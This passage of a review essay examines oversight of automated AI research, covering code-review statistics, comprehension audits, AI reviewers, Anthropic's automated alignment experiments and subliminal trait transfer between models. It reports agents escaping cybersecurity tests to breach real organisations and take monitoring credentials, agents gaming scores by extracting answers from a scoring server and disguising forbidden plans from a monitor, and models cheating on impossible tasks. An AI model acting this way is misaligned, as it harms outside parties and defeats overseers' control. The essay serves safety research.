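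Disclosure is of limited use if nobody can check it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen only some of this evidence, through other work with the company. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

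### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

The oversight gap compares the oversight that research gets with the oversight it needs, which Lermen's reading-rate calculation does not do. Chan and colleagues define oversight as people understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by finding errors in AI-written code.

They treat a company's capacity for oversight, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools, separately. A company can have plenty of capacity and still leave a wide gap in oversight, because checking takes time and money or because somebody is careless.

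Automation can widen or narrow the gap between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. The gap widens if agents run more experiments, if their results are harder to understand, or if researchers lose the detailed knowledge they gained by doing the work themselves. Faster progress also makes each decision matter more, since the next model may be a bigger advance over the last. But agents leave logs and written reasoning that no human researcher would produce, and a company can monitor them continuously, which people would not tolerate. Agents may also come to make fewer mistakes than people. If they take over routine work, researchers have more time for checking, though Chan and colleagues note that the researchers may spend it on making AI more capable.

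Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation and its effects. Six of them bear closely on the gap.

| Measure | What a company would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team experiments | Share of deliberate sabotage that the usual checks catch | Sabotage on instruction may differ from the real thing |
| Retrospectives | Defects in samples of AI work, by how closely people reviewed it | Nobody counts defects that stay hidden |
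| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts to undermine research | A low count may mean poor detection |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions about training runs, compute and release | Staff may understate it |
| Time use | Hours that researchers spend on checking | Hours do not measure attention |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Practice may differ from the rules |

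The retrospectives come closest to measuring the gap, but they take the most work, and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in research. Combining measures helps. Chan and colleagues would be seriously concerned if AI systems were taking a larger part in major decisions while defects in their work were rising, even if neither figure was alarming alone.

OpenAI counts how often people step in during an agent's task, but this count doesn't show whether a researcher understands the code or just keeps asking for changes until the output looks right.

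### Code review becomes the bottleneck

Anthropic has already run into the limit that the third premise describes. In *When AI builds itself*, it reports that human review became a new bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code. Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the speed of a whole process is limited by the parts that haven't been sped up. Engineers were merging eight times as much code as before, so someone who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need a full working day to read all of it with the same care.

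A company can remove such a bottleneck by having people review less. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 that the company had reached the third of his four "steps of AI adoption", where automatic reviews check the work and people intervene only for exceptions. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. These are individual accounts, and neither man measured how many of his colleagues work the same way.

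Public code provides firmer evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* analysed code changes from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, human review comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level for changes with no detected AI use, and to 36% for changes with detected AI use.

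These figures suggest that reviewers are doing about as much as before, but for nearly three times as much code. Output has risen to 2.8 times its old level and comments per line have fallen to between 36% and 46% of their old level, so the number of comments per contributor is roughly 1 to 1.3 times what it was. This is approximate because the output figure is a median and the comment figures are pooled averages.

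A person other than the author still formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use, a similar share to 2024. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for changes made with AI, but that difference disappears when each contributor counts equally. Reviewers might also be commenting less because the code has fewer obvious faults. Frontier companies may review their private code differently, so the study shows a trend in the wider field but doesn't measure the gap at Anthropic or OpenAI.

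### Warnings that came too early to be heeded

Two incidents from 2026 show how a company can have the means to notice a problem and still miss it. In the first, OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents going online without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to agents using the message board and decided the test did not need to stop.

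Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an unknown AI agent had attacked it. On July 19, OpenAI's agents got into some of the company's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the monitoring tool. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack, five days after Hugging Face announced it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's first account was only a basic overview, and that the full technical report did not appear until August 26.

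OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. The investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for completing tasks by unauthorised means. The same thing happens in Stix and colleagues' hypothetical story, where it seemed to depend on nobody noticing. OpenAI noticed, but only after models had received some of those rewards.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found six in which Claude models had compromised the real systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the test environment had been connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. Willison (2026) pointed out that the earliest case dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.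 Two of the three organisations hadn't detected anything before Anthropic contacted them, CyberScoop reported.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had checked a random 1,000 runs, it would have had only about a 4% chance of including one of the six. For an even chance, it would have needed to check more than 15,000. Once the company decided to look at every run, it found all three cases within about a week, although it had already had the records and the capacity to review them for months.

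Both incidents happened during tests in which companies had told models to attack computer systems, so they are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary research. Anthropic also notes that its incidents happened without safeguards that come with its public models. However, misbehavior might be harder to detect in ordinary research. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in and announce it. If an agent quietly changed a successor's training data, there would be no outside victim to notice and report it.

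### Asking people to explain the work

In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits* proposed a way to test whether employees understand the AI-made research they approve. An independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as a change to the training recipe or an experiment and its conclusions, and studies it before telling the team. The people responsible then get short notice of a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like a thesis defence. They must explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, without using AI to produce their answers.

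Each important aspect of the work must be understood by someone on the team, though no one person has to understand all of it. The auditor asks what the team understood when it approved the work, because anything learned afterwards could not have helped it catch a mistake. If there is a serious gap, the team fails, and the company must pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team shows that it understands. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release and has to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals face no punishment, which gives them less reason to cheat.

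A few random audits can detect a widespread loss of understanding. If a share *f* of a company's work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

If only 1% of the work would fail an audit, auditors would need to do about 230 random audits to have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. They would then need clues about where to look, such as an unusually large change that nobody commented on.

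Some evidence suggests the audits would find gaps. The proposal cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. An older experiment on automation found that people check more carefully when they feel accountable for a decision, so the prospect of an audit might itself improve review.

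Passing an audit would not show that the work is safe. The standard doesn't require staff to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably. A team could describe every step of its training method and still have trained a misaligned model. An error of scientific judgement doesn't count as a failure if the team understands what it did.

Nobody has yet tried these audits at a frontier company. A proposed pilot of 22 audits would take three months, about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the initial training. That is a small burden for a frontier company, but the pilot would not impose any pauses, which are probably the larger burden. If the pilot found few gaps, the company still wouldn't know whether its staff understood their work well or the questions had been too easy.

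### What AI reviewers would have to achieve

The main counterargument to the third premise is that AI can also do the reviewing. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they enter the codebase. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers and any checks in place at the time had missed those bugs.

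Catching a third of the bugs isn't enough to keep up with the growth in code, however. Suppose a company merges eight times as much code, and its other checks miss as many bugs per line as before. An AI reviewer that caught a third of those bugs would still leave more than five times as many as the company started with. To keep the number from rising, it would have to catch seven in eight. This calculation is pessimistic, because AI-written code may become more reliable than human code and some of the extra code may matter little. But it also assumes that people review each line as carefully as they used to, which is doubtful given the open-source figures.

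The retrospective test also doesn't measure false alarms, which can use up the human time that an AI reviewer is supposed to save. It doesn't measure how many of the faults that people catch Claude would have missed, which a company would need to know before replacing human review with AI review instead of using both. And the bugs were faults in a consumer service, whereas an AI system trying to sabotage research would choose changes that look harmless.

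Reviewers also need to make different mistakes from the systems they check. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher wrote that staff had "no choice but to ask another astra" to read Astra's work. A second copy can catch slips, but if the first copy misunderstood the problem, the second may well misunderstand it in the same way. A company could measure this by planting known faults, including deliberate sabotage, in realistic research. It could then have a copy of the same model, a different model and a careful person each review the research, and compare how many faults they find. It would have to repeat the comparison for every new generation of models, because both the model that wrote the research and the model reviewing it would have changed.

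If AI reviewers matched careful people on such tests, companies could reasonably stop having people read everything. They would still have to protect the reviewers from the agents under review, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials from a monitoring tool. They would also have to act on what the reviewers found. On June 27, OpenAI's software raised an alarm and people let the test continue, so a company relying on AI review would need to decide in advance which alarms stop the work and who may restart it.

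## Experiments in which AI does alignment research

Alignment research would have to produce reliable AI reviewers, and companies hope to automate that research as well. In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments on how well its models could do it. The significance of the results depends on the kind of research, because people can judge some kinds much better than others.

### Three ways of judging research

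In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge its quality. The easiest kind to judge is what he calls "number-go-up" research, where the only question is whether a score improved. The standard example in capabilities research is lowering a model's loss. Alignment examples include reducing how often a model flatters its users. The score can still be misleading if it improves for the wrong reason, but everyone agrees on what it is.

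Ordinary empirical science takes more judgement. Reviewers have to assess whether an experiment was well designed, whether the explanation fits other evidence, and what the explanation predicts. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of doing this, because further experiments rule out bad explanations and mathematics provides strict methods of proof. He puts a lot of alignment research in this group, such as the finding that models trained to write insecure code become misaligned in other ways. Other researchers can repeat and vary that experiment. They can also look inside the model and run tests at computer speed, which biologists can't do with a brain.

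Conceptual research is the hardest to check, because people have to decide whether to believe it by thinking and arguing, without an experiment or proof. Carlsmith's examples from outside AI are philosophy and futurism, where experts go on disagreeing for a very long time. In alignment, this kind of work includes identifying threats that no current system poses, and combining many results into a judgement that a new system is safe. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions.

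People who can't judge a result directly can sometimes judge the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook may trust it because of its authors' reputation and peer review. Carlsmith points out that this support is weaker for AI. A researcher usually has good reason to think a colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer, but may have no such evidence about a model.

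### A weak teacher and a strong student

For its first experiment, published in April 2026, Anthropic deliberately chose a problem whose solutions could be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two models to represent people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small, weak model, the teacher, labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a larger model, the student, trains on those labels. The problem is to find a training method that lets the student do better than its teacher.

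The measure is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

*PGR* = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

*W* is the weak teacher's test score, *S* is the student's score after training with the method, and *C* is the score the student would get if trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. For example, if *W* is 60% and *C* is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 puts the student at about 65% and a PGR of 0.97 puts it at just over 79%.

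The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel. Each had its own workspace, and all of them could use a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored any set of predictions. They recovered 0.97 of the gap within five days, after a total of 800 hours of work. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

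The agents came up with their own methods, including some in directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. One method that recovered 0.93 rewarded the student for giving confident answers that stayed the same when the two replies swapped places. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), giving each agent a different, rather vague starting point helped. Without one, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the human researchers. Making them follow a fixed sequence of steps hurt their progress badly.

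Anthropic suggests that having many ideas might make up for a lack of research judgement. That is plausible when testing an idea takes little time and compute, as it did here, where each training run took less than two hours. It would help much less when a test takes a month and a large share of a company's chips.

The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 also overstates the agents' advantage. Two people working ordinary days for a week put in somewhere over 100 hours, compared with the agents' 800, and the people were tuning existing methods instead of searching for new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for the test examples as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge made the test more like a practice exam.

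The researchers therefore tried two of the agents' methods on tasks that had not been used in the search. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on checking mathematics. On checking code, it recovered 0.47, about twice the human result. The other recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code.

A trial on a production model went less well. Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, and got an improvement of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the full write-up it had recovered 0.78, so it isn't clear that anyone tried the 0.97 method at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect the result was weak because they used too simple a way of getting the model's opinions. They also say the agents' ideas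 tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

### Gaming the score

The agents also looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and found several that none of the researchers had predicted:

- In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so the student could choose it and ignore the teacher.
- In coding, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also worked out which AI model had written each program and which models were more often right.
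- They trained the same method many times from different random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- They extracted correct answers from the scoring server. An agent would change its prediction for a single example, leave the rest alone, and see whether its score went up or down.

Wen and colleagues patched some of these holes, and the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten for hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries. It could do so partly because the task was well defined. The student was supposed to learn from the teacher, so a method that ignored the teacher was plainly cheating. In research without such a clear goal, it may be hard to tell cheating from a real discovery.

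### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment, published in August 2026, was closer to what companies do in post-training. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, choose a method, and write a short paper describing it before seeing any results, so that it couldn't change its account to fit them. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model. A separate program then scored the result.

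The rules blocked the easiest shortcuts. The agents couldn't train on test questions or have a stronger model write the training data. They also had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. Their overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap to perfect behaviour that they closed on each benchmark. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. The program also rejected methods that caused a clear drop in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

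| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States, under pressure, something it otherwise treats as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
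| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

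For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly held up under Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents new situations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the response. This is better evidence of transfer than the April experiment provided, probably in part because the set of benchmarks was wider.

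A follow-up test supports that explanation. Chen and colleagues had one team work on prompt injection with a single benchmark. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−12%). Someone therefore has to choose a good set of benchmarks before the agents start, because a method can score well on a poorly chosen set and still do little or no good on other benchmarks.

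Even with several benchmarks, higher scores didn't always mean safer behaviour. On deception, where a lower Petri score is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, an average method from the agents' leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so this is weak evidence that the later gains didn't make the model safer, but it is a reason not to read the table as a measure of safety.

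The fixes also made instruction-following worse for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them. The check let these drops through because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. In longer runs on two larger models, the agents could get much better safety scores by making the model refuse harmless requests, and most rejected attempts were rejected under the rules against this. A later version of the paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and its abstract describes general capability as "largely" preserved.

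### The comparison with researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

However, the people never saw any results, so they couldn't improve their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20% for the human proposals. But the 20% is an average over six researchers' ideas, and Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best of them. Both relied on much the same mechanism, training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without it. Chen and colleagues take the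 result to support a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and found no difference. That seems to conflict with *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which found in October that people were still pivotal in automated research, especially in coming up with ideas. The results probably differ because the agents in *Aligning Autoresearch* were creating benchmarks, which means deciding what is worth measuring, while Chen and colleagues had already chosen what their agents would measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current research agents aren't good enough at locating cheats in research.

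Cheating was rarer in August than one might have expected from the April experiment. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent only reran the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed it. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, and it relied partly on the agents' habit of writing down what they were doing. Anthropic warns that future models may not do that.

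### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

A small trial at the end of the August study came closest to the argument about pivotal systems. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, while the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%.

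This is direct evidence that a model can improve the measured alignment of a somewhat stronger successor, as the "chain of successors" idea requires. But Sonnet 5 used the Petri score to choose among its attempts, so the 65% result is better than a fresh test would show. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the two models were two points apart on the capability index. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Petri also tests for known failures, so a successor that had an unfamiliar flaw or could recognise the audit might score just as well.

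### How honest systems could produce a false assurance

Somebody still has to judge from all these scores whether a new system is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that automated research could go badly wrong at this step, even if no AI system is scheming. Writing for AISI, they set aside two better-known dangers, which are deliberate sabotage and research that simply fails. When research fails, people at least know that they have no solution. Like Wentworth and Demski, they worry about research that looks right but isn't, and they work out how it could lead a company to confidently deploy a misaligned system.

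In this account, each generation of agents helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming. That estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring. Producing it involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically unreliable. One is deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about a system with real power. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same mistake. Other tasks lack a clear standard but are still easy to judge. For example, people easily recognise a picture of a bus, even though they find it hard to define what makes it one.

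Human researchers make errors on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in AI research could be harder to find. The first is that if training rewards research that human judges approve of, it removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they miss. People also write to please reviewers, so this is partly a difference of degree, but reviews don't directly alter a researcher's brain the way training alters a model.

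Second, the mistakes may be unfamiliar. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a human reviewer might not think to look for it. This mistake is easy to fix once noticed, but models can also pick up much subtler clues about who wrote a text.

Third, a solution for superintelligence might depend on arguments that people can't follow at all. In Anthropic's April experiment, Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. But the researchers expect methods that are hard to verify if training rewards only results.

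The last problem is that copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so they may all make the same mistake. Suppose that ten studies each have an even chance of missing a scheming system. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. But if there is also a 10% chance that a shared false assumption about how models behave makes all ten miss it, the total chance is about one in ten. Each paper could be sound given its assumption, and an overall assessment that treated the studies as independent would still understate the risk by a factor of about a hundred. More research of the same kind would barely reduce this risk, and the volume would make the shared assumption harder to spot.

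Other sciences have recovered from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, and physicists abandoned the idea only after experiments and Einstein's theory undermined it. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on such corrections, because the decisive experiment may be the deployment of a misaligned system. This is the critical-try argument applied to the safety assessment instead of the system. The argument is much weaker if companies can deploy a system in stages and withdraw it when something goes wrong.

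The paper shows how such a failure could happen but not how likely it is. Its evidence about existing models comes mostly from errors that people caught. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Such figures can't include errors that nobody catches, so a low count would not refute the argument either.

### Possible remedies

Better human review would help, for example through trained judges, structured discussion, or reports that point to the most important decisions. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this would be enough, and consider two ways to train agents for work that people can't judge well.

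One approach is to train agents on a similar task that people can check, and rely on the skill to carry over. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would then be good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, an agent could become excellent at predicting their results without learning anything useful. And nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over without a way to judge the harder task, and the lack of one was the original problem.

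The other is scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge work that would otherwise be beyond them. In one version, two AI systems debate a claim until the disagreement comes down to a point small enough for a person to settle. This works best for a series of deductions, where one faulty step is enough to reject the conclusion. A safety assessment depends more on weighing many pieces of uncertain evidence. Some of the small questions still need difficult judgements, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another, and current methods have no good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are linked.

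Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on both problems. Researchers could test whether AI help lets non-experts correctly answer questions that otherwise only experts can answer. They could have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another try to find them. They could also have agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check properly.

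### Whether alignment research can keep up

Automation may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research if more of its results can be scored. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is the case, because developers can train a model, test it and adjust the training, while nobody can safely measure what a misaligned system would do with real power. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour. The researchers worry that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

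In *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought expects automated empirical research on alignment to arrive at about the same time as automated capabilities research, since both need the same skills. He is more concerned about conceptual work, including benchmark design. His third type is the direct work of making a particular system more aligned, such as checking its training data. He warns that people might be better at this work than at measuring its results, in which case maximising a score could produce a worse system than following their best judgement. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), the forum user frmsaul wants the safety community to build more benchmarks so that AI systems improve at safety research as quickly as at capabilities research. Even with more benchmarks, people would have to decide which scores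 are worth raising.

Carlsmith accepts that conceptual work is the hardest to automate, but he thinks automated empirical work could make it easier. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on the methods people use to check AI research. They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI help let people find them. They could also train models on easy problems, test them on harder ones that people can still check, and use the results to predict how they would behave on problems too hard to check. AISI proposes similar experiments, so it and Carlsmith largely agree about what to try next. They disagree about how far success on questions with known answers would justify trusting AI on questions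 whose answers are unknown.

Suppose that agents can do 80% of capabilities research but only 50% of alignment research, and that they work ten times as fast as people. If people do the rest at their old speed, capabilities research becomes 3.6 times as fast and alignment research only 1.8 times. If the automated alignment work also produces better ways of checking, and these double the speed of the half that people still do, alignment research becomes 3.3 times as fast, which nearly closes the gap. These numbers are invented, but they show that Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on agents taking over conceptual research completely.

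He gives other reasons to expect a smaller gap. Like Shah, he notes that capabilities research needs judgement too. Models that flatter users or cheat on tests also hinder capabilities research, so companies have a commercial reason to fix those faults. Many alignment experiments also need less compute than capabilities experiments. However, a mistaken safety assessment might be impossible to undo, whereas a failed training run usually wastes only time and money.

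The 2026 experiments support the first half of Carlsmith's case, since agents made rapid progress on alignment problems that had a usable score. They provide little evidence for the second half. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong training partly because it could help people supervise research they can't judge, but the agents' method did not clearly work on a production model. Carlsmith's approach also depends on models behaving naturally while people study them, which a scheming model might not do.

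## Experiments on whether flaws pass from one model to the next

The fourth premise is that a flawed automated researcher will produce flawed successors. It could pass on its own traits by writing or grading the material its successor trains on, shape the successor deliberately, or make honest mistakes that later research builds on. Researchers have tested the first of these routes many times, though mostly with small models and trivial traits. There is much less evidence about the other two.

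### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up another's trait from data unrelated to the trait. Their paper appeared in *Nature* the next year. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated their basic experiment with models that anyone can download.

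Researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and then had it continue sequences of random numbers. A filter discarded everything except properly formatted numbers, and 10,000 of the remaining sequences became training data for the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction. A control student trained on numbers from a copy that had never been given the instruction. The researchers then asked both students to name their favourite animal.

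Students usually picked up the teacher's favourite, and the effect was stronger for politicians than for animals. With the Chinese model Qwen, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the student whose teacher had been told to love Trump named him in about 78%. A statistical classifier could barely tell a teacher's numbers from the control numbers, so a company that inspected such data would probably have found nothing wrong. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a European model. Even in Qwen, some students became less likely to name their teacher's animal.

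*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A preference works like a small push in one direction on the model's internal activity, and the push slightly changes everything the model writes, including numbers. A student that learns to imitate those numbers picks up much the same push. One result supports this explanation: researchers couldn't produce some traits, such as a love of raccoons, by pushing the model directly, and those traits didn't pass to students either.

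*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traits more worrying than a love of owls also pass from teacher to student. One teacher cheated in every game against a chess program that it could not beat fairly. Students that learned from its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's, although the student's training data contained neither names nor French. A flaw that appears only in certain circumstances can therefore pass to a student, at least in part. In both tests, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the text alone.

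### When the two models have different origins

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed through numbers only if teacher and student shared a base model or already behaved very similarly. They also proved that if the two start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher. The need for a shared base or similar behaviour is important because a successor pretrained from scratch doesn't share a base with its predecessor.

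Later experiments found some transfer between different models, though much less than between matching ones. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo varied what small teacher and student models had in common. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median rise among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their data in a different order, only 19% did, and the median rise was under one point.

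Experiments that train models on numbers may also make the barrier look stronger than it is in practice. Companies train models on prose and code too, and Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose. A company may post-train several models from one base, in which case a successor starts from the same weights as its predecessor.

Tang and colleagues ran a second experiment that resembles grading. The student wrote its own text, which did not mention the animal, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token. The teacher's preference still passed to the student. A few hundred distinct texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000. However, removing animal names from the teacher's probabilities greatly reduced the effect, so much of the signal was fairly overt. An ordinary grade contains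 much less information than a full set of probabilities, so it may transfer less of the preference.

The effect may not occur in a company's own training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. Tang and colleagues found transfer without LoRA, but in a model with only 160 million parameters.

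### Ten generations of owls

To test whether a trait lasts beyond a single step, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, repeated the number experiment ten times in a row. Each generation was a fresh copy of Qwen trained on its predecessor's numbers. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer, the next generation in 55.6%, and the tenth in 21.1%. After the first step, the trait lost about 10% of its strength per generation on average. The true rate of loss could be higher, because two of the three chains were chosen because their teachers produced plenty of usable data.

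When Vo and colleagues removed the standard system prompt used in training, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls. A probe of the models' internal activity still found the trait on every test prompt. A company that tested only what the models said without the system prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested seven traits, including flattery and misalignment, in chains of models. Each model produced text that openly showed the trait, and the next model trained on it. Most traits faded or held steady. In the trials that used documents, traits grew in only 12 of 270 chains, and the quality of the writing usually collapsed when they did. Traits grew reliably only under preference training, in which a model learns to favour some answers over others, and even that growth mostly disappeared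 if each round started again from the original model.

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, took two models that refused 20 harmful requests and trained them in rounds on their own answers. In each round, the model learned to answer as it would have if it had also seen a harmless cue, such as a word of praise. Compliance with other harmful requests rose from 31% to 97% in one model and from 26% to 94% in the other, while performance in mathematics held up. Feedback from a simulated user who praised the refusals also made one of the models less safe. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not have this effect.

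| Experiment | What each round learns from | Where each round starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Predecessor's numbers | Original model | Slow fading |
| Roe and colleagues, documents | Predecessor's documents | Original model | Growth in 12 of 270 trials |
| Roe and colleagues, preferences | Preference for predecessor's answers | Predecessor's weights | Reliable growth for some traits |
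| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Model's own answers, with a cue | Predecessor's weights | Large growth in unsafe answers |

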